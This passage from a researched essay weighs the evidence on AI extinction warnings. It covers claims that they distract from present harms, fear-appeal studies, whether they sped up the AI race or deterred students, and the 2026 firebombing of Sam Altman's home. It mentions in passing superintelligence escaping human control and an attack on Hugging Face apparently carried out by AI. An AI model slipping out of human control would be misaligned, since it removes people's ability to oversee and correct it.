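Another premise is that if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from real harms. The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI grew to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed the one about catastrophic risks, the reverse of what they would expect if talk of extinction controlled the legislative agenda.

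Swoboda and colleagues make a weaker case about companies. They say that firms care about immediate harms to their brands, and mention that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline. One company's response to one incident is little evidence of how an industry steers public debate. They also say there is "no evidence" that talk of existential risk increases investment, which is different from having evidence that it doesn't. They rely heavily on Grunewald, whose data end in 2023, for the claim that present harms kept their share of attention.

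The last premise is more clearly false. Even if talk of extinction brought in investors and flattered executives, attention to present harms could still grow, because total attention to AI can grow. Someone who had never thought about AI before September 2026 may have started with Coxon and then read about data centres. The Contrarian, which is critical of the alarm, acknowledges that the warnings got more lawmakers seriously discussing regulation and prompted a burst of activity in states and cities.

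The two concerns also overlap more than the dispute suggests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three AI risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Random choice would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so the experts were far from agreeing on a single priority. The top two risks are not specific to either camp. For example, Gebru worries about the concentration of power, and so do people who fear that a few companies will build a machine nobody can control.

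Many remedies also address both present harms and the risk of extinction. If the law makes companies report serious incidents, protects employees who speak out and gives independent researchers access to models, it helps uncover both biased systems and dangerous ones. Other remedies help with only one problem. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing prejudiced or toxic text from training data, which may reduce bias but do nothing to stop a superintelligent machine. A regulator with few engineers has to choose which of these remedies they work on.

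Some people who fear extinction say that talk of present harms also draws attention away from extinction. Yudkowsky has complained that small modern problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. He and Gebru each think the other's subject gets attention it does not deserve, which suggests that their disagreement is about how big the risks are. Grunewald came to the same conclusion. If Hubinger's odds are right, lawmakers could reasonably move some of their attention from deepfakes to extinction, even though this would hurt victims of deepfakes.

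People in poorer countries have a particular reason to care who sets priorities among AI risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North have decided which AI risk matters most, although disinformation has already done damage in countries such as Kenya. The paper does not dismiss existential risk, but it questions whose lives the people setting priorities have in mind. Measuring total attention cannot answer that question.

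Concern about extinction is most likely to compete with concern about present harms when legislators trade one kind of protection for another. The draft Great American AI Act would give up many state laws in exchange for stronger federal rules on the most advanced models. AI companies wanted to get rid of those laws long before Coxon resigned, but fear of extinction could give legislators a reason to accept the deal. If Congress passed the act and it eliminated a state law against discriminatory hiring software, critics would have a much stronger example of distraction than the EU's AI Act.

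## Does fear move the public to act, or put it off?

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction usually want the public to act, for example by pressing legislators for stricter rules. Some critics, including a few who share the fear, think such warnings leave most people unmoved or make them feel helpless. Psychologists have had a similar argument since the 1950s, mainly about health messages. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour.

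### Witte's model

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, now one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. According to the model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach her. If the threat seems slight or remote, the message has no effect. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether she can take it.

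Psychologists call the belief that a recommended action works response efficacy, and the belief that one can carry it out self-efficacy. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) gives examples of messages meant to raise each. The response efficacy example describes vaccination as the best protection against tetanus. The self-efficacy example tells readers that they can easily reduce the risk of a cyberattack by using secure passwords and remembering to log out.

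If the listener thinks she can deal with the danger, she follows the advice. Witte calls this danger control. If the threat seems too great for her to do anything about, she tries to get rid of her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, decide the danger is exaggerated or get angry with the person scaring her. Witte calls this fear control. After seeing a picture of a diseased lung on the packet, a smoker who thinks she can quit may throw away her cigarettes, while one who has failed to quit five times may just turn the packet over.

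Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, combined the results of many earlier experiments and found, consistent with the model, that strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also made people strongly confident that they could do something effective. Without that confidence, strong fear provoked the most defensive reactions. If the same is true of AI warnings, making them more frightening will help only when listeners also have something useful to do.

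### What the health experiments found

A larger analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), covered 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or no frightening message. On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what the messages advised by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, meaning that about 61 percent of people in the frightened groups would score above the comparison groups' average, instead of the 50 percent expected if fear made no difference.

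Messages that included a statement about efficacy had a larger average effect (0.43) than those without one. Messages without one did not backfire on average, and Tannenbaum and her colleagues could not identify any circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Results from 21 samples that compared high fear with moderate fear did not support an older theory that the most frightening messages would put people off.

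Individual studies show how much efficacy can matter. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 experiment on antismoking messages, the more threatening messages had no effect on intentions (−0.01) when people had little confidence in the advice, and a large effect (0.81) when they had a lot. Smalec and Klingle found an even wider gap for messages about bulimia, from −0.60 to 1.40, but with only 22 people in each comparison.

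In an analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals worked better when they said that the recommended action was effective. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no detectable difference. This second result is tentative, because researchers varied the two messages independently in only one of the studies that varied either. If it holds for AI, campaigners should spend less time explaining how easy it is to write to a legislator and more time explaining why writing would make a difference.

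Most of these experiments measured what people thought or intended, and intentions are easier to change than habits. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening section, and vaccination rates were the same for both versions.

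Frightening messages can backfire in individual studies even if they do not on average. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

### Fear about the climate

Fear appeals work much better on some subjects than on others. The table gives the average effects that Bigsby and Albarracín found on people's intentions and behaviour, in standard deviations.

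| Subject | Comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16 | 0.55 |
| Vaccines, disease and weight | 30 | 0.52 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 33 | 0.32 |
| Smoking | 29 | 0.27 |
| Alcohol and drugs | 8 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 3 | 0.16 |
| Driving | 6 | 0.13 |
| Other | 11 | 0.13 |
| Dental hygiene | 11 | 0.10 |
| Environment | 11 | 0.06 |

Messages about the environment did worst, perhaps partly because one person can do little about it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because messages about brushing teeth and driving more slowly did not do much better, and anyone can do those things.

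Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues ran a far larger experiment, with 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). They tested eleven messages and exercises that experts had proposed, including a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a social media post about how much eating less meat and dairy could cut emissions. They could also volunteer for a tedious task of picking out particular numbers on a screen. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

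The doom message increased willingness to share the post by 12.1 percent, more than any of the other ten interventions. But people who read it earned fewer trees than the control group. Among people who doubted climate change or were only moderately convinced of it, the message also reduced support for climate policy.

Fear may not be why participants planted fewer trees. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and participants in the online survey may have lost patience. One of these interventions asked participants to write a letter, for a child to read in the future, about what they were doing for the climate. It increased support for climate policy more than any other intervention but also reduced tree planting, which fits fatigue better than despair. After Vlasceanu and her colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, some still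 appeared to reduce planting, while five others, not including the doom message, now appeared to increase it.

The researchers also suggest that vivid descriptions of disaster may have made a few trees seem pointless. This explanation is close to what Witte's model predicts, but they did not test it.

The increase in sharing does not show that fear makes people spread more fear. Participants only said they would share the post, which takes almost no effort, and the post was about something people could do, not about doom.

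Before anyone saw the results, other researchers had asked academics and members of the public to predict how well the interventions would work in the United States. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting accurately, and neither did better than simple rules such as assuming no effect. This is a good reason to be wary of anyone, on either side of the AI debate, who is sure how the public will react to a warning.

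### How far these results apply to AI

Health messages usually ask people to do something that protects them personally, such as quitting smoking. Individuals can't protect themselves from a superintelligent machine in this way. They can write to a legislator, sign a petition, give money or join a protest, but these actions help only if many others do the same. People would also benefit from a treaty on AI whether or not they had campaigned for it. Climate change poses the same problem, so the climate results are probably a better guide to AI than the results on cancer.

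Campaigners could ask people to change a personal habit, such as using chatbots. This approach has a poor record on climate. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people the size of their carbon footprint, as many environmental agencies do, failed to change their behaviour.

AI also differs from climate change in that fewer people accept the danger. In the 63-country experiment, average belief in climate change was nearly 86 out of 100. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that most people think extinction by AI is much less likely. Many listeners may therefore stop at the first step of Witte's model, because they do not believe the threat is real or close.

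People may change the subject when they hear a doom warning because they find it far-fetched or because they find it unbearable. Critics who say that such warnings make people stop paying attention often overlook this difference. Better evidence might interest the sceptics, but it would only frighten the others more unless they also learned of something that could help. To blame fear for public inaction, a critic has to show that people believed the warning before they turned away from it.

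Some of the warnings of September 2026 gave listeners little reason to think that anything would help. Anyone who heard Hubinger admit that Anthropic still lacked a plan for superintelligence could easily conclude that the experts had no answer. Coxon did imply that a change of course would help, but mostly companies and governments would have to make it. Bigsby and Albarracín found no clear harm from messages that cast doubt on the recommended action, but only 17 of their comparisons involved such messages.

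More encouragingly for campaigners, Tannenbaum and her colleagues found in health research that fear works better when people have to do something only once, such as get an injection, than when they have to keep something up, such as a diet. Fear may therefore be better at getting people to sign a petition or vote for a candidate than at getting them to press a government for years.

### Extinction against jobs and children

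Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared extinction warnings with other warnings about AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

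Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among the oldest participants and people who had voted for Trump. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

These results are fairly good evidence that Americans in 2025 thought other dangers gave them stronger reasons to act, but they are not evidence that extinction warnings put people off. A forced choice always ranks some theme last, even if all six would lead more people to sign a petition. The survey had no control group that saw no messages, and it did not record whether anyone signed anything. It also tested only three messages about extinction. With so few, one badly received message can lower a theme's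 average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

Focus groups gave another reason to doubt that the ranking predicts action. People cared a great deal about jobs but seldom thought of losing one to AI as a political matter, and many saw retraining as their own responsibility. So even the message people find most compelling may lead them to retrain rather than contact their representative.

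Trippenbach and his colleagues argue that the extinction messages scored poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They base the claim about death on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. But Tannenbaum and her colleagues had tested three of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death, and none held up, even though 89 of their 248 samples involved such messages.

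Trippenbach and his colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence that this theory applies to AI. The survey results fit a simpler explanation just as well, that many people think job loss is more likely than human extinction. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that helped produce the paper, overstates the evidence when it says that the message test validated its findings about psychological barriers.

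The paper's four authors all have a stake in the answer. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. Their co-authors work for the Centre for Future Generations and for Blue State, a campaign agency. All four want stronger rules on AI and believe extinction is a real danger. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail with others. But people who plan campaigns for a living have a professional interest in showing that the choice of message matters.

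They still want to prevent extinction. They hope that anger about jobs or about chatbots that harm children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They acknowledge that legislators might stop at something smaller, such as age limits for chatbots. The plan also has a problem with honesty that they do not discuss. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks about jobs because jobs poll better may win useful laws, but her listeners will not know what worries her most.

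The paper's prediction that extinction would not hold the public's attention looks weaker after Coxon's posts spread widely in September 2026. Trippenbach and his colleagues could reply that seeing a post doesn't mean acting on it, just as sharing didn't mean planting trees. Coxon also had advantages over a line of text in a survey, including a resignation, a name and a face.

### An hour of argument

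A longer and more personal warning had a clearer effect at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

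Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Those who had heard little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

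If talk of extinction usually triggered denial, more of the newcomers would probably have lowered their estimates. But they had chosen to spend an evening on a book that says everyone will die, so they were probably less inclined to avoid the subject than most people. No comparison group heard a different talk, and people who answer the same questions an hour apart, with the speaker in the room, may feel they should have learned something. Soares was also assessing his own talk. Nobody checked whether anyone wrote a letter or gave money afterwards.

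The two results are compatible because the Harvard audience heard a detailed argument, while the American survey participants read single sentences. A sentence may be too short to persuade anyone that an unfamiliar danger is real. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made people take the danger slightly more seriously, which is further evidence that people don't automatically deny it.

An experiment that tested Witte's model on AI warnings would be more useful than another ranking of messages. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an extinction warning with no advice, the same warning with a specific action and reasons to think it would work, a warning about jobs, or something unrelated to AI. They could then count how many people in each group contacted a legislator in the next month. If the warning without advice produced less action than the unrelated text, critics would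 have good evidence that fear discourages people from acting.

### What people say and what they rank

Many people say they are concerned about AI when pollsters ask them directly. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed with that year's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. According to Trippenbach and his colleagues, polls have fairly steadily found that around 60 percent of people are concerned about losing control of AI.

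People answer differently when they have to choose between problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Participants ranked the use of AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems.

Both results can be accurate. A voter may sincerely agree that nobody should risk human extinction and still choose a candidate because of the price of food. Agreeing with a pollster also takes little effort. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, asks people how far they agree that "AI requires regulation", and someone can strongly agree and never think about it again. The ranking is more useful to legislators who want to know what might lose them an election.

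But the ranking may underestimate concern about AI, because it treats AI as separate from the other problems. In the same five-country survey, 57 percent were worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Someone who expects a chatbot to take their job may well choose unemployment as the bigger problem.

General concern about AI also rose sharply at about the time that extinction warnings became common. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was 50 percent in June 2025. The warnings of 2023 may have contributed, but ChatGPT reached the public in the same months and gave people other reasons to worry. Concern did not rise further over the next two years, while the warnings continued,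 which suggests that repeating them had little effect on general opinion. Pew asked about AI in daily life, however, so its figures could miss a change in fear of extinction.

People who fear uncontrollable AI tend to want more rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that they also tend to worry about misinformation and insufficient regulation. The fear may make people want regulation, or general distrust of institutions may produce both.

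The average response may also be the wrong measure of a campaign's success. Political movements usually depend on a small number of committed people, and a message that bores or repels most of the public could still recruit enough of them. The Seismic Foundation divided its respondents into twenty groups and judged two especially easy to mobilise: well-educated AI users who worry about their own jobs, and older, fairly affluent voters who worry about the world in general. Trippenbach and his colleagues estimate that these two groups contain about 51 million people in the five countries. If extinction warnings persuaded even one in a hundred of them to campaign, the movement would gain about half a million people.

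### Crying wolf

Many people worry that false alarms about AI will lead the public to ignore a real danger, as the villagers did in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Someone who remembers OpenAI's false alarm over GPT-2 may dismiss the next warning, even if the next model is dangerous.

Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms do some harm, though less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. In a 2009 paper, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, after allowing for other differences. About three quarters of US tornado warnings at the time were false alarms. Deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher when the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The most natural explanation is that people ignored the warnings, though Simmons and Sutter did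 not observe this directly.

Hurricane research is more reassuring. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they evacuated. People may be more forgiving of hurricane false alarms because they can follow the storm on television for days and see why the forecast changed. Tornado warnings give people only minutes, and afterward they often never learn how close the danger came.

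In a laboratory study published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt icy roads, using advice that varied in how often it was wrong. People trusted and followed the advice less when it gave more false alarms, but the effect was fairly small. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice led to better decisions. A forecast of a 30 percent chance of frost is not wrong just because the night stays mild.

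Estimates of p(doom) could protect the people who give them in the same way. A figure like Hubinger's makes survival the more likely outcome, so he would not be proved wrong if humanity survived until 2036. But newspapers tend to print "could kill us all" in the headline, and readers who remember only that will feel that he raised a false alarm. Short deadlines are riskier still. Marcus Williams gave three years, so he will look badly mistaken in 2029 if governments do nothing and everyone is still alive.

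The comparison with weather is limited because the public can learn how reliable forecasters are from thousands of warnings, but nobody can build up a record of correct extinction forecasts. An AI warning that led people to prevent a disaster might even look like a false alarm. This happened with the year 2000 bug. Programmers spent years repairing old software, very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded there had never been a problem.

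The public still seems to be listening. Coxon drew a far larger audience than most signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, even though more than three years had passed since the statement without a catastrophe. The recent attack on Hugging Face probably helped. People who warn of extinction may therefore keep the public's trust for longer by pointing to smaller dangers that have already proved real, as long as they do not exaggerate those too.

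## Have the warnings backfired?

People who warn of extinction want companies to develop AI more slowly or under better control. Some critics say the warnings have had the opposite effect. Others blame the warnings for harm that the people giving them didn't intend, including an attempt to kill the head of OpenAI. To support any of these claims, a critic needs some idea of what would have happened without the warnings, and that is usually the weakest part of the argument.

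### Did fear of AI speed it up?

In March 2026, Gary Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who kept announcing the arrival of AGI had wanted to slow AI down but had only sped it up. He wrote that they gave the companies that make language models free publicity by telling the world that these models would soon change everything. The publicity was more believable because they seemed independent of the companies.

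Marcus's case rests partly on the forecasts being wrong. In the summer of 2025, he drafted a passage saying he could hardly find a field in which language models truly acted without human help. That claim is much harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face a year later. If the models are as powerful as the warnings imply, investors would probably have noticed without predictions of extinction, and the free publicity would have mattered less.

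The history of the AI companies is better evidence that the warnings backfired than their publicity is. In February 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence. Three months later, he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and Musk feared what Google might do with it. The two men and several colleagues announced OpenAI that December. Its founders had other motives, including scientific ambition, but fear of what a careless or selfish rival might build was among the main reasons they gave. Some of OpenAI's staff later decided that OpenAI was too careless and left to found Anthropic in 2021. The fear helped create two of the leading competitors in the race that worries people like Coxon.

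In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, had helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this, and Yudkowsky was by then one of OpenAI's fiercest critics. But there is other evidence for the claim about DeepMind. Its founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run.

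Safety research also made AI products better. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others published a method for training a system on people's choices between pairs of behaviours, so that machines could learn goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions helpfully, and it became an important part of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success pushed Google and others to release their own chatbots.

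Powerful language models would probably exist by now without OpenAI, as is often argued. Google researchers published the design behind today's models in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation, and Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. But the models might not have arrived as soon, because Google was holding its chatbot back from the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fear of AI therefore probably brought the commercial race forward, though nobody can say whether by months or by years.

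The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that AI was dangerous and that someone would build it whatever they did. Anyone who believes both has a reason to build it first. Yudkowsky accepts the danger but wants governments to forbid the work, and anyone who followed his advice would not have started an AI company. He could fairly say that Altman adopted only half of his argument. Marcus could answer that people who spread an alarming idea should expect others to use it for their own ends.

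### Did the warnings make governments want AI?

In a related argument, Marcus says that a government that hears a machine could take over the world may decide it had better own the machine. He builds on a point by the writer Casey Mock, who thinks that people in AI safety expected officials to be sensible and respond to a good argument, and did not consider what impulsive or ideological officials might do after hearing that this technology was the turning point in history.

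Both writers have in mind the quarrel between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary. Amodei would not let the department use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control. Hegseth turned to OpenAI instead, and Altman signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype", and concludes that governments have taken the technology "by force". But by Marcus's own account, Hegseth found a willing supplier, as governments routinely do, rather than taking Anthropic's models against its will.

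Governments also wanted AI long before the warnings became common. In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months later Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT and seven months before the one-sentence statement on extinction. None of these governments needed predictions of human extinction to take an interest in AI, because military planners can see the use of a machine that guides drones or breaks into computers.

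A few writers combined the warning with a call to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligence, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence might escape human control, but that the United States still had to reach it before China. He expected the American government to take over the project eventually. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The commission may not have got the idea from Aschenbrenner, but his essay shows how easily a warning about AI's power can become an argument for seeking that power.

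Officials can also accept the claim that AI is powerful and reject the claim that it is dangerous to its owner. Emil Michael of the Defense Department did roughly this in September 2026, when he dismissed the "doom loop" while his department went on buying AI. People who give warnings cannot prevent this, but they can make it less likely by saying clearly that, if they are right, even the government that wins the AI race will lose control of its AI.

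### Do warnings frighten people out of useful jobs?

Jensen Huang thinks the warnings will do damage by slowing AI down. He told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from using AI was a greater danger than the catastrophes people predict. He also argues that if forecasts deter graduates from becoming software engineers and the United States then needs more of them than ever, the forecasts will have caused a shortage.

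Ma reports Huang's reasons for expecting such a need. Huang estimates that AI has created more than half a million jobs in the last few years, because companies that adopt it grow faster and hire more people. He also distinguishes an engineer's task, writing code, from her purpose, solving problems. AI may take over the task, but he thinks the world wants at least a thousand times as much code as people now write, so there will be more problems to solve. Economists call the general idea the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal when steam engines became more efficient.

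Ma adds that demand for software engineers is rising, according to the hiring site Indeed. This supports Huang less than it seems to, because the rise started from a low point. In 2025 Indeed's index of American software job advertisements was still about a third below its early 2020 level. Huang's figure of half a million jobs is his own estimate, and it may include many jobs for construction workers and electricians at data centres, which are not evidence that graduates should study programming.

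In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University updated their study of payroll records for jobs that AI can affect. They found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Software development is one of the exposed occupations, so a student who avoids the subject because she has heard that beginners struggle to find work may be well informed.

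Students do seem to be turning away from computing. In an autumn 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, about six in ten of the members that responded reported falling undergraduate enrolment. The survey cannot separate the effect of Amodei's forecasts from that of layoffs at technology companies or an older friend's failed job search. If the forecasts keep students away, a shortage would appear only several years later, when those students would have graduated.

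The effects of such a forecast have had longer to appear in radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than people within five or ten years. Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed Canadian medical students and reported in 2019 that about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice did not, because of anxiety about AI. This directly supports the first half of Huang's argument. But the profession kept attracting doctors. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that vacancies and pay were also very high. Hinton was wrong about the timing and his forecast frightened some students, but ageing patients and a growing number of scans explain the vacancies at least as well as his forecast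 does.

All of this concerns forecasts of job losses. Huang groups them with warnings of extinction, but the two affect a student's choice of career differently. A student who expects AI to replace programmers might become a nurse instead, but expecting everyone to die is no reason to prefer nursing. A few people have changed their plans because they feared extinction. Forbes reported in 2025 that some students had left Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because they thought AGI was close, in some cases to work on AI safety. There are far too few of them to cause a shortage of workers in any field.

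### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate but hurting nobody. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), surveillance video allegedly shows him hitting the building's glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

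Prosecutors say he was carrying kerosene and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that the document called for killing AI executives and their investors and listed names and addresses. In it he allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. He also wrote of "our impending extinction".

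He had been writing about the subject for months. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes from "A Eulogy for Man", one of six long posts he published online between January and March. In it, he argued that advanced civilisations usually conquer weaker ones, that a few insecure men had decided to build a superior machine anyway, and that a warrior is willing to die and to kill for his ideas. So there is good evidence that he believed AI would wipe out humanity and connected that belief with violence.

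It is less clear how far the belief explains the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer told a hearing in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The court also heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not then asking for that. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. A psychotic man can still get the theme of his delusions from something he has read, and the warnings may have given him a target without causing his illness. An expert witness might be able to tell a jury more, but newspaper readers cannot judge this from his posts.

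Supporters of the industry blamed the warnings for the attack within two days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as writing that "the doomers" should look hard at what they had helped to incite. Robert Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, reports that Krishnan also called the attack the "logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and that Chris Lehane of OpenAI said such ideas "do have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against AI alarm, made the most careful version of the accusation. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, by the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026), she says that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even when nobody calls for violence.

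Weiss-Blatt's account of the mechanism is plausible, and it fits Kruglanski's theory that a chance to matter can draw people into extreme acts. She could also cite an earlier warning sign from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter after callers told police that Sam Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had helped found Stop AI, a protest group. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of its leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence.

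Krishnan's claim that the attack follows logically from the book is wrong. Killing one chief executive would not stop OpenAI, let alone its rivals, so even someone certain of extinction would have no good reason to try it. Yudkowsky wants governments to agree to halt the work and enforce the agreement. In TIME in 2023 he wrote that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks such a treaty, a sentence critics often quote. A treaty backed by military force is very different from a private murder, but a disturbed reader may remember only that the danger is great enough to justify killing.

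The groups that campaign against advanced AI condemned the attack at once. The president of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Commentators had described the suspect as an activist for PauseAI, which wants a halt to the most advanced systems. PauseAI replied in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None openly called for violence, but in December he wrote that it was close to midnight and "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him.

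Stop AI had a similar encounter with him. According to Goldman, he introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He received a firm yes and stopped posting, several months before the attack. Both groups refused to help him, which counts against the idea that they encouraged violence in private. But Weiss-Blatt's complaint is about what they say in public, so this evidence doesn't rebut it.

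The groups also argue that they make violence less likely. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said nonviolent protest gives people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* makes the same case for a movement built on solutions instead of despair. This fits psychologists' findings on efficacy, since someone who can see a useful and lawful action has less reason to feel desperate. A warning without advice may therefore be the most dangerous kind to give an unstable listener.

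Wright turned the accusation on Silicon Valley. He thinks people are not morally responsible for crimes that others commit after reading their words, but that it is fair to ask which words make crimes more likely. On that question, he sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than the sight of rich men blocking those arguments in politics. He cites Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation and the candidates who support it. Wright has no evidence that the attacker was thinking of Brockman's donation, but the attacker's post about "a few insecure men at the top" who had already made the choice for everyone fits Wright's explanation.

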